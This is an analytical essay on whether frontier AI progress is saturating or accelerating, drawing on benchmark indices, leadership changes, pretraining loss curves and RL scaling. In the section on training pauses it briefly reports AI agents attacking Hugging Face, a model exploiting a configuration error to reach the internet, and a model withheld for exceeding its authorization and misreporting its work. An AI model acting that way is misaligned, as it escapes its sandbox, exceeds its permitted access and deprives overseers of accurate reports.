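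But moving only o3's date would be unfair, since GPT-5 also existed before its launch. The people who saw a plateau in GPT-5 were also looking at a model that OpenAI had already surpassed, at least in mathematics. A comment on the Redwood Research blog quotes the company's announcement, made shortly before GPT-5's launch, of an experimental model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI said it did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics "for many months".

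Restricted releases make the release date even harder to define. GPT-6 Astra went first to selected customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, but OpenAI planned to open it to paying users soon afterwards, so the choice of date matters little. It matters more for Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were using the model to find software vulnerabilities before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Other tools may have contributed, but Mythos was probably having visible effects while it had no general ECI score and so did not appear on the public frontier.

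### The pauses and the missing model

In the second half of 2026, safety problems became a new source of delay in model releases. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company tightened its requirements for training and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The post opens by claiming that frontier capabilities are "rapidly accelerating". If both statements are true, capabilities are advancing faster than the public record suggests. However, OpenAI has an obvious interest in making both claims, because it wants credit for its technology and its caution, and the post's opening gives no measurements of the acceleration.

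Pausing training is easy to confuse with withholding a finished model. But a pause delays the capability itself, so any resulting slowdown is real, while withholding a model delays only when the public learns about it.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL training resumed on 1 October. At 15 ECI points a year, eleven days amount to less than half a point, which is too little for any published index to detect. Permanent requirements could matter more. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. If that delayed each run by a few weeks, a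 company doing several runs in sequence could lose a noticeable part of every year.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a missing data point. According to Gangwar, OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. The company held it back in late September. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

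Outsiders therefore saw one step instead of two. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-6.2 is roughly GPT-6.1 with these faults corrected, but if it is, most of its capability existed about two months before its release. At the recent pace, scores rise 2.5 points in two months. That is more than the average new record adds, but well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. So far, the delays are large enough to distort a comparison of one season with the next, but too small to hide a doubling of the pace over a year or more.

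It is also debatable whether GPT-6.1 should count from September. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is less useful as well as dangerous, so the weeks spent fixing it may have been part of making it capable.

Unreleased models raise the same problem on a larger scale. If a company kept several generations of models to itself, outsiders could not tell from release dates alone whether its progress was speeding up.

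### Which release patterns would count

Since the release of o1, a typical record has added 1.8 points and come about seven weeks after the previous one. Each hypothesis implies a different change from that baseline.

| Hypothesis | What releases would look like |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Records still come every seven weeks but add less than a point each, or many flagship models appear and few set records |
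| Steady rate | Size and frequency offset each other, for example 3.6 points every fourteen weeks |
| Level shift | One or two very large steps, after which the yearly gain returns to its earlier level |
| Continuing acceleration | Steps stay at 1.8 points while the interval shrinks to five weeks and then four, or steps grow at the same interval |

A short gap between records is not enough to establish the first pattern. Since the first reasoning models, the longest wait for a record has been 104 days, between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. July's run of twelve models without a record ended when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Six months without a record would be stronger evidence, because the trend would have risen by about seven points and luck could hardly explain a shortfall of that size if several companies had released flagship models in that time. One would still have to check that those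 companies weren't all holding back better models.

Whether the fourth pattern is already present depends on whether the comparison starts with o1 or o1-mini. Records came at a rate of 6.3 a year between o1 and GPT-5, and 8.4 a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. They added 1.8 points each in both periods, so the pace rose from 11.5 points a year to 14.9. But o1 scored well above the trend, which makes the months after it look slow. If the first period starts three months earlier, with o1-mini, the two periods are almost equally fast.

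## What a change of leader shows

The frontier at any moment is the leading company's score, so it rises at that company's pace. It can therefore speed up simply because a faster-improving company takes the lead.

Suppose company A scores 150 points and gains 12 a year, while company B scores 144 and gains 20. B closes the 6-point gap at 8 points a year, so it catches up after nine months, when both score 159, and then takes the lead.

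| Time | Company A | Company B | Frontier | Frontier's gain over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 144 | 150 | |
| 6 months | 156 | 154 | 156 | 6 |
| 12 months | 162 | 164 | 164 | 8 |
| 18 months | 168 | 174 | 174 | 10 |
| 24 months | 174 | 184 | 184 | 10 |

The frontier's pace rises from 12 points a year to 20 and stays there, although neither company speeds up and no breakthrough occurs in month nine. The acceleration is real in the sense that the best available model now improves faster, but it is no reason to expect the pace to rise again.

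If every company improves at a steady rate, one can overtake the leader only by improving faster, so a change of leader can steepen the frontier but never flatten it. A lasting slowdown therefore means that the leader has slowed or is holding back its best models, and that no rival has been fast enough to take over. This makes a flattening frontier more informative than a steepening one, which a change of leader alone can produce.

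The frontier can also rise steadily while individual companies run out of ideas. Suppose a new training method adds 15 points in its first year and only 5 in its second, and each year a different company starts using a new method from the current frontier. The frontier then rises 15 points every year, even though each company's own progress slows after its first year.

More competitors also raise the top score, partly because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If each score has a random error of 2 points, going from two equally good contenders to four raises the top score by about 0.9 points on average. That gain happens only once, but if the field doubled over a year, a true pace of 14 points a year would look like about 15. Doubling the field again, to eight, would add another 0.8 points.

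### Who has led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after March 2023. Epoch AI found that no later model led for nearly as long, and the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the leader changed 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

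In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, only nine of those 17 changes of leading model passed the lead to another company. In the other eight, OpenAI beat its own record. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, the time in the lead divides as follows.

| Company | Days with the top score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 668 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 124 | 15% |
| Google | 39 | 5% |

So OpenAI led for most of this period. It held the lead for six or seven months at a time on three occasions, and Google interrupted it twice, for 16 and 23 days. The seven-week figure mainly reflects how often OpenAI released a better model.

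Many of the leads were also tiny. According to ProPakistani, Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead on the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the September table, but each score has an uncertainty interval about six points wide. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the chance that Fable 5 was really the better model on this scale is about 60%.

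Some of OpenAI's leads depended on its Pro versions, which use more computing power on each answer. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro led Gemini 3 Pro by two points, but the standard GPT-5.2 led by only a quarter of a point.

A lead change can even disappear when Epoch AI refits the index. In the edition Epoch used to compare open and closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156.6, takes the lead from GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and holds it for two weeks. In the September table, it scores 154.6 and never leads.

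Anthropic led for about twelve weeks after releasing Fable 5. OpenAI then retook the lead with GPT-6 Astra, the tenth time the lead had changed companies since February 2024. Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page summarizing that researcher's work, gives scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis gave a different ranking at first. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes how the company revised its index twice within a week of Astra's launch. In the first version, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61. Four days later, after Artificial Analysis had dropped a saturated science test and added new ones, the lead was 57 to 55. Three days after that, another set of tests brought both models to 53, though neither model had changed. Across the three versions, Artificial Analysis raised the share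 of private tests from 20% to 45% to make it harder for models to benefit from memorised answers.

By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led that index, and then Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed it with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This lead also depends on the settings. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 is ahead only at its maximum setting. One step lower, it ties with its rivals at 62.

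### OpenAI's break and Anthropic's

OpenAI's models have largely set the frontier since late 2024. The frontier has risen at a steady pace of nearly 15 points a year, and the three models that define that pace, o1-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, are all OpenAI's. A change at another company might therefore not show up in the frontier while that company was behind.

nostalgebraist's argument of November 2026 starts from this point. OpenAI's trend became steeper in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each roughly doubled its pace, once, and then carried on in a fairly straight line. If so, the second break need not be the start of a new and faster era. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from RL that OpenAI had got a year or more earlier.

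As a rough check, the table below shows the rate of gain in Epoch's scores between a company's best models at the start and end of each stretch. The rate is the gain divided by the time between the two models.

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14.9 |
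| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 12.5 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Fable 5, June 2026 | 21.4 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 19.9 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 13.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 5.5 |

OpenAI's line fits the argument well, with one break in 2024 and no sign of a second. The break is much larger than twofold here because the first stretch begins with the slow year after GPT-4.

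Anthropic's trend is less clear. Its rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.7 after August 2025, which is consistent with a doubling given the errors. But the earlier rate was uneven. Anthropic improved by 15.5 points a year up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, by 6 points a year from then until Opus 4.1 in August, and by 21 points a year after that. Moving the dividing line to February 2025 gives 15.5 points a year before it and 16.1 after it, so the acceleration almost disappears. The fast improvement since August may have been a recovery from a slow half-year.

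Ending the comparison at Fable 5 also makes the recent pace look faster. Fable 5 came out twelve days after Opus 4.8 and scored almost five points more. If Anthropic had continued at 21 points a year, its best model would have scored about 167 by early September, but Fable 5.1 scored 164. That shortfall is within the error of a single score, but it doesn't support the view that progress in Anthropic's public models was still accelerating.

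A more direct objection to the idea that RL simply arrived later at Anthropic is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released ten months before the end of 2025, was already a reasoning model. It beat Anthropic's previous best by 7.5 points, much as o1-mini had done at OpenAI. The later change therefore cannot have been the company's first use of RL.

The difference could have been the scale of RL. A company can train its first reasoning model with a modest amount of RL and multiply the amount in each later model. According to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work, OpenAI and Anthropic both said early that year that they could keep up their rate of RL scaling for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. If Anthropic went through the steepest part of this scaling later than OpenAI, nostalgebraist's account could still hold in a modified form. Unlike a permanent doubling,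 this explanation would also give us reason to expect Anthropic's pace to fall back at some point.

The main rival explanation is that AI tools made Anthropic's researchers faster. Anthropic is where one would expect to see this first. Second Thoughts describes a near-consensus among insiders that the company had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered in late 2025 and early 2026, with an especially strong lead in coding agents. (The ECI gives a different impression, with Anthropic's best model five points behind OpenAI's at the end of 2025.)

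The two explanations predict different things. If Anthropic's break came from adopting RL late, OpenAI should not have a second break, because it has already had the benefit of RL. If coding agents caused it, OpenAI should speed up too once its own agents are good enough, and Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating as the agents improve. Up to September 2026, OpenAI's public models fit the first prediction. But METR's finding that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before relies partly on models that Anthropic had not released, and public scores cannot settle a dispute about those models.

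Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's own trend but roughly on the industry's. On Anthropic's index, it represented six months of progress in two months. Todd cites an outside estimate, possibly a little too high, that converts this result to about 161 on Epoch's scale, the ECI. Epoch's trend line for the whole frontier was just under 160 in early April. Todd suggests that Anthropic, which had lagged on the ECI, may simply have caught up.

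He found the same pattern in revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. This would happen even if neither company sped up. Because total revenue is a sum, its growth rate changes gradually, whereas the growth rate of a maximum jumps when one company overtakes another.

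### Does a bunched field mean saturation?

When several companies have almost equally good models, people often conclude that they have all reached the same limit. This reasoning has some basis, because if capability had a ceiling, the leader would reach it first and slow down, and the others would catch up.

The leading companies' scores have moved closer together. In August 2025, the best company on Epoch's table was 14.7 points ahead of the eighth-best. A year later, the gap was 7.3 points, and Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart. The gap narrowed because the eighth-best score rose by almost 20 points, while the top score rose by 12.5, close to its usual pace. If the leaders had been hitting a ceiling, the top score would have slowed.

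Followers can improve faster than a leader even if the leader doesn't slow down. They can use methods the leader has published or its former employees bring with them, and they know in advance which approach works. They can copy more directly by training a model on a stronger model's answers. If they can buy the same chips, they can also match the leader's training runs.

Estimates of training compute suggest that catching up takes much less compute than leading. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of the speculative estimate of 7 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. xAI's Grok 4 used perhaps 80 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower than it. Evidently, a developer doesn't need equal access to chips to get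 close to the frontier, and equal access isn't enough to get past it. Second Thoughts similarly judged that three of the five companies that could afford to build frontier models were not getting success for their spending.

Bunching may be better evidence on whether AI models have started to speed up their own improvement. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecasting scenario, had the leading company pulling away from its rivals by late 2025, because its better models would produce better training data and research ideas, which would lead to still better models. The blogger gleech points out that OpenAI and others were instead clustered around the same level, and takes this as weak evidence that the feedback loop had not yet started. The evidence does seem weak, because a loop that ran at several companies at once, or whose products rivals could quickly copy, would also leave the field bunched.

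### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer a way to test the ceiling idea. Their developers are mostly followers. The size of their deficit depends on two things:

gap in points = leader's pace × follower's lag

The gap in points between the leader and its followers shrinks if the followers get quicker, because the lag shrinks, or if the leader hits a ceiling, because the pace falls. In the second case the lag may even lengthen, since followers reach the plateau long after the leader did. The gap in points is therefore the better test.

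In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about three months on average. Its later *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* found a four-month lag for the period since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). A day-by-day count from Epoch's September table suggests that the average gap grew from roughly five and a half points in 2025 to nine in the first seven and a half months of 2026, whereas a ceiling would have narrowed it.

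Four months seems too short a lag for a gap of 8 points. At 14 or 15 points a year, 8 points is more than six months of progress. Three of the leading open-weight models of early 2026, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, came out between five and seven months after the frontier had first passed their scores, which is closer to the lag that the 8 points imply. The data are too imprecise to support the claim that the lag grew by a month.

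Both known biases in the comparison make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. The closed companies have unreleased models that the index can't include, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers optimise harder for benchmarks. The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight model was six or seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity.

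The gap can also close quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut the gap from ten points to five in July 2026 with a score of 157.3, which the frontier had passed only in March. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Several open-weight releases in a row that narrowed the gap while the top score did not rise would look like saturation. But in July the top score had been unchanged for only five weeks, and Astra raised it in September.

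### What a lead change can show

A change of leader is better evidence about the companies than about the field. It can show which company is ahead in which areas. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores from November 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but fewer restrictions.

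| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

Google's model was last on two of the tests and first on the third. That week, a company that automates office work and one that writes software would have named different leaders, so a single index would have ranked the wrong model first for one of them.

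Even within one subject, which model leads can depend on the choice of test. Artificial Analysis had found Astra stronger than Fable 5.1 at programming tasks done through a command line, but Epoch's software engineering score put Fable 5.1 ahead. The ranking also changes when price is considered. TRT Haber reports that when the two models tied at 53 in September, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

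Changes in which companies lead and which fall behind also help show whether a slowdown is one company's problem or a general one. Meta is the clearest case. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 was one point behind the frontier. Its next flagship, Llama 4 Maverick, came out in April 2025 and was not a reasoning model. It scored only four points more than Llama 3.1 and was almost twelve points behind the frontier. Other companies had gained far more in the same nine months, so the slowdown came from Meta's own approach. A year later, after changing that approach, Meta released Muse Spark and gained nearly 20 points.

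Google's line in 2026 looks like a milder version of this. Between November 2025 and August 2026, its best public score rose by only four points, while Anthropic's rose by more than twelve. This was partly because Google's newest models that summer were from its smaller Flash series, so the scores are weak evidence of the best model it could have built. By the autumn it had released Gemini 4, and Carbon briefly led the Artificial Analysis index.

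A stall is evidence about AI in general only if the companies stall together while using different methods. If one of them keeps improving, the others' trouble is evidence about their own choices, and the frontier keeps advancing at the pace of the company that chose better.

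## The case for saturation

AI progress has not saturated so far. The highest ECI score was still rising by about 15 points a year in September 2026, and METR's November update puts the doubling time of the time horizon at 3.6 months. The case for saturation is therefore mostly a forecast. Its supporters argue that the sources of recent gains, such as larger pretraining runs, more RL and more chips, will soon run short or stop improving models, or that language models have a limit that none of these can raise.

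### Diminishing returns to pretraining

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave them all 100% would have a loss of zero.

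In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, or compute:

*L* = *k* · *C*^(−0.05)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute and *k* is a constant that depends on the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% cut. Another 11% cut takes another tenfold increase, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

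The scaling law can therefore hold exactly even as returns diminish, with each improvement costing ten times as much as the one before. People who say the law still holds and people who say larger runs aren't worth the money can both be right.

The usual reply is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Most tokens in a computer program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on understanding what the program does, and a better model raises the probability of the right choice there tenfold, from 5% to 50%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.023, or a few percent.

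Long tasks magnify small improvements further. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 2% of steps will finish a 100-step task 13% of the time. If it makes one in 1% of steps, it will finish 37% of the time. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model completes half the time, so steady proportional cuts in error would produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

Developers can't use any of this to predict which abilities a given fall in loss will bring, or whether those abilities will be worth the cost. That uncertainty made the argument of late 2024 hard to settle.

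### The "scaling wall" of late 2024

In the autumn of 2024, news reports claimed that the leading developers were no longer gaining enough from larger pretraining runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's next two major releases seemed to confirm this. GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed people in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, but GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

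Transformer attributes the retreat to two temporary causes. The first is a shortage of chips. Another hundredfold increase would have required a training run of about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. By You's estimate, this would have occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to run experiments and to serve customers, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute.

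The other cause was that developers had found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance, mainly RL on smaller models. OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI explains that this would have required a lot of high-quality training data and a lot of testing, which is slow and expensive on a large model. OpenAI didn't have time for this because Anthropic was ahead in coding and the public was expecting a model called GPT-5.

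A company will release much the same models whether its current approach has stopped yielding gains or it has found a better use for its chips. Outsiders could have told the two cases apart from the models' losses, but the leading developers did not publish them.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

OpenAI did so in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charts the log-perplexity, or loss as defined above, of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki measured the loss of base models, which have been through pretraining but not RL, on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company keeps out of its training data. OpenAI's researchers have long trusted this test. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among the company's staff, quotes one joking that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

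The last column below converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The model behind OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 | 0.76 | 47% |
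| Level at which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Microsoft's figure comes from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, who tested Microsoft's model on OpenAI's code with OpenAI's permission. Zvi quotes him as saying that the model is in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

As Zvi reads the chart, OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, released fourteen months after it. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and continued through GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model has a lower loss still. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156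 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

The pessimists of 2024 were therefore right that the base models inside most of OpenAI's products had nearly stopped improving. Most of what users gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from RL, reasoning and other later stages. But GPT-4.5 shows that a larger model still predicted text better, and the losses of 2026 show that there was still plenty of room for improvement. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) is a fair description of 2026, though "plateau" describes what OpenAI shipped in the previous three years quite well.

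### Could the bend be an artefact?

The early part of the curve may be too flat because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Zvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the switch from the tokenizer used in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the one in GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it cuts a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict.

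Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and the new one into 280, and both models have a loss of 0.91 per token. The total loss on the file is 273 for the older model and 255 for the newer one, a 7% improvement that the chart doesn't show. An uncounted improvement of that size, spread over three years, would roughly double the early rate of progress and reduce the speed-up from sevenfold to about fourfold. It would not explain the fall since February 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. Suleyman suggests that companies report the loss per byte of text instead, which avoids the problem.

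Zvi reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI scaling, has a broader concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. The small sample is less of a problem than it sounds because every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult sample shifts all the losses together and doesn't bend the line. A false bend would require something that favours the newest models in particular. If the held-out code is recent, for example, models with recent training data would do better on it partly because that data covers the latest software libraries.

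A real fall in loss may also mean less than it seems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure doesn't capture anything after pretraining, including the large gains from reasoning. He links the loss of 0.76 to a sudden run of results on open mathematical problems, but Zvi points out that the models were improving in many other ways at the same time, so the link may not be causal.

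Pachocki cautions that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Code contains arbitrary choices that no model can predict, so this minimum is above zero. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss, but if it were zero, the same fall would remove only about a tenth. OpenAI therefore expects the curve to flatten eventually, even as smaller falls bring larger gains in intelligence. This is reasonable, but it means that a flattening loss curve would not be good evidence that capabilities are saturating, and defenders of scaling could explain away almost any curve.

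### Catching up after a pause

In *gw's Shortform*, the blogger gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for a sevenfold speed-up that looks like strong evidence of acceleration. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and used chips that had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. About five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2, which is enough time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that those take three to four months. gw considers this the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

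The old scaling law supports this reading. Starting from a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.156 in one year would require about 45 times as much compute. Compute for the largest training runs grew only about three- to four-and-a-half-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, so one year's growth could hardly account for the fall. But the whole fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would require about 37 times as much compute over roughly three and a half years, or a little under threefold a year. By that estimate, the drop in 2026 brought OpenAI back to about where steady scaling would have taken it. This is only a rough check, because the exponent comes from other data and older training methods.

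OpenAI mostly agrees. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI doing the research, although he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. If catching up explains most of the fall, the loss should soon start falling more slowly again. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the pace since February 2026, but about a year and a half at the average pace since GPT-4.

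A new pretraining plateau would slow overall progress but probably not stop it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. The reasoning models' ECI scores still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured prediction loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text.

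If the same share applied to the closed models at the frontier, a pretraining plateau would cut the ECI's rise from about 15 points a year to 8, with a range of 5 to 11. That would count as capability saturation, but would be close to the pace Epoch AI estimated for the years before 2024. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over. A developer that could no longer improve its base models would put more effort into other methods, and might also exhaust them sooner.

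### Reinforcement learning from a small base

The saturation argument about RL is stronger because it explains the acceleration of 2024 and predicts its end. When developers began training reasoning models, RL took a small share of their compute, so they could increase that share very quickly without a much larger budget, which they can do only once.

Suppose RL starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while total training compute grows fourfold a year. After about fifteen months, RL uses half of the total. It then cannot grow much faster than the total, so its growth drops from a hundredfold a year to fourfold. If each tenfold increase in RL compute brings a similar gain, the gains from RL scaling then arrive 70% more slowly.

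In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast on similar grounds that gains from reasoning training could slow within a year. Epoch AI's scores show no such slowdown in overall progress. OpenAI's o3 had 147.1 points in April 2025, and a year later, after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest score was almost 15 points higher. That matches the average pace for the whole reasoning era.

The forecast may still have been right about RL. OpenAI's losses show that its pretraining sped up in early 2026, as the forecast year was ending, and better base models could have made up for weaker gains from RL. Splitting the record at o3 and at GPT-5.2 Pro, the last OpenAI model to set a record before the base models improved, gives this idea some support.

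| From | To | Points a year | OpenAI's pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | o3, April 2025 | 17.7 | Nearly flat |
| o3, April 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 12.2 | Nearly flat |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 15.0 | Falling fast |

The pace fell by almost a third while the base models stayed the same, then partly recovered when they improved. Replacing GPT-5.2 Pro with the standard version lowers the middle figure to about 9.5. But every score here is uncertain by a couple of points, so over eight months chance could produce most of the dip. The table is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but it isn't enough to confirm it.

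If OpenAI's pretraining really improved seven times faster and nothing else had changed, we would expect frontier progress on the ECI to have sped up again in 2026, but up to September it hadn't. Either the fall in loss matters less than Pachocki believes, its effects take longer to appear in released models, or another source of progress was fading.

Ord explains why gains from RL might fade. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token. At a loss of 0.9, each token carries about 1.3 bits of information that the model failed to predict, so 10,000 tokens of text can teach it up to 13,000 bits. In the simplest kind of RL, a model that writes 10,000 tokens attempting a task learns only whether it passed, which is at most one bit. As models take on longer tasks, they write more tokens for each pass-or-fail result. RL has still been worthwhile because that one bit concerns exactly what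 the developer wants, whereas most of what a model learns from web text is useless for that purpose.

Ord also compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one showing how performance rose with RL training compute and the other with the compute used on each answer. He estimated that RL compute needed twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so an improvement that takes 100 times more compute per answer would take 10,000 times more RL compute. These charts cover one model family on one kind of test, and better training methods can change the slope.

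Spending more on each answer has its own diminishing returns. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* looks at experiments in which models made many attempts at each problem. Between about 20% and 80% on a benchmark, scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as many attempts, each ten-point gain requires a little more than doubling the number of attempts. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of these attempts recurs with every answer.

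From February 2025 to November 2026, a time horizon that doubles every four months doubles about five times, compared with three times at the earlier pace of seven months. If the doubling time returned to seven months now, models would keep those gains and stay about sixteen months ahead of the old trend. People living through this level shift would probably experience it as a stall.

### Chips, power, text and money

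Pretraining and RL run on the same chips, so a shortage of compute would slow both. You told Transformer that building a model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require almost fivefold annual growth, which he calls ambitious but perhaps feasible. The largest training runs have grown somewhat more slowly than that, by ten to twenty times every two years.

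The power supply illustrates the slowdown. The largest sites built for a single AI company reach about one gigawatt in 2026, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Towards the end of the decade, a two-gigawatt site with better chips might train a model with about 900 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. Over the roughly seven years between the two models, that is growth of only about 2.6-fold a year.

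Text is also running short. For the most efficient training, the amount of text should grow with the square root of compute, so a run 900 times larger needs about 30 times as many tokens. By a rough estimate, a run that size would need more than 1,000 trillion tokens, while the usable supply of natural text may be 200 to 300 trillion. Developers would have to train the model on all of it four or five times. Repeating text a few times does little harm, but each further pass improves the model less. Developers can also generate text with other models, which works best in subjects where software can check the result.

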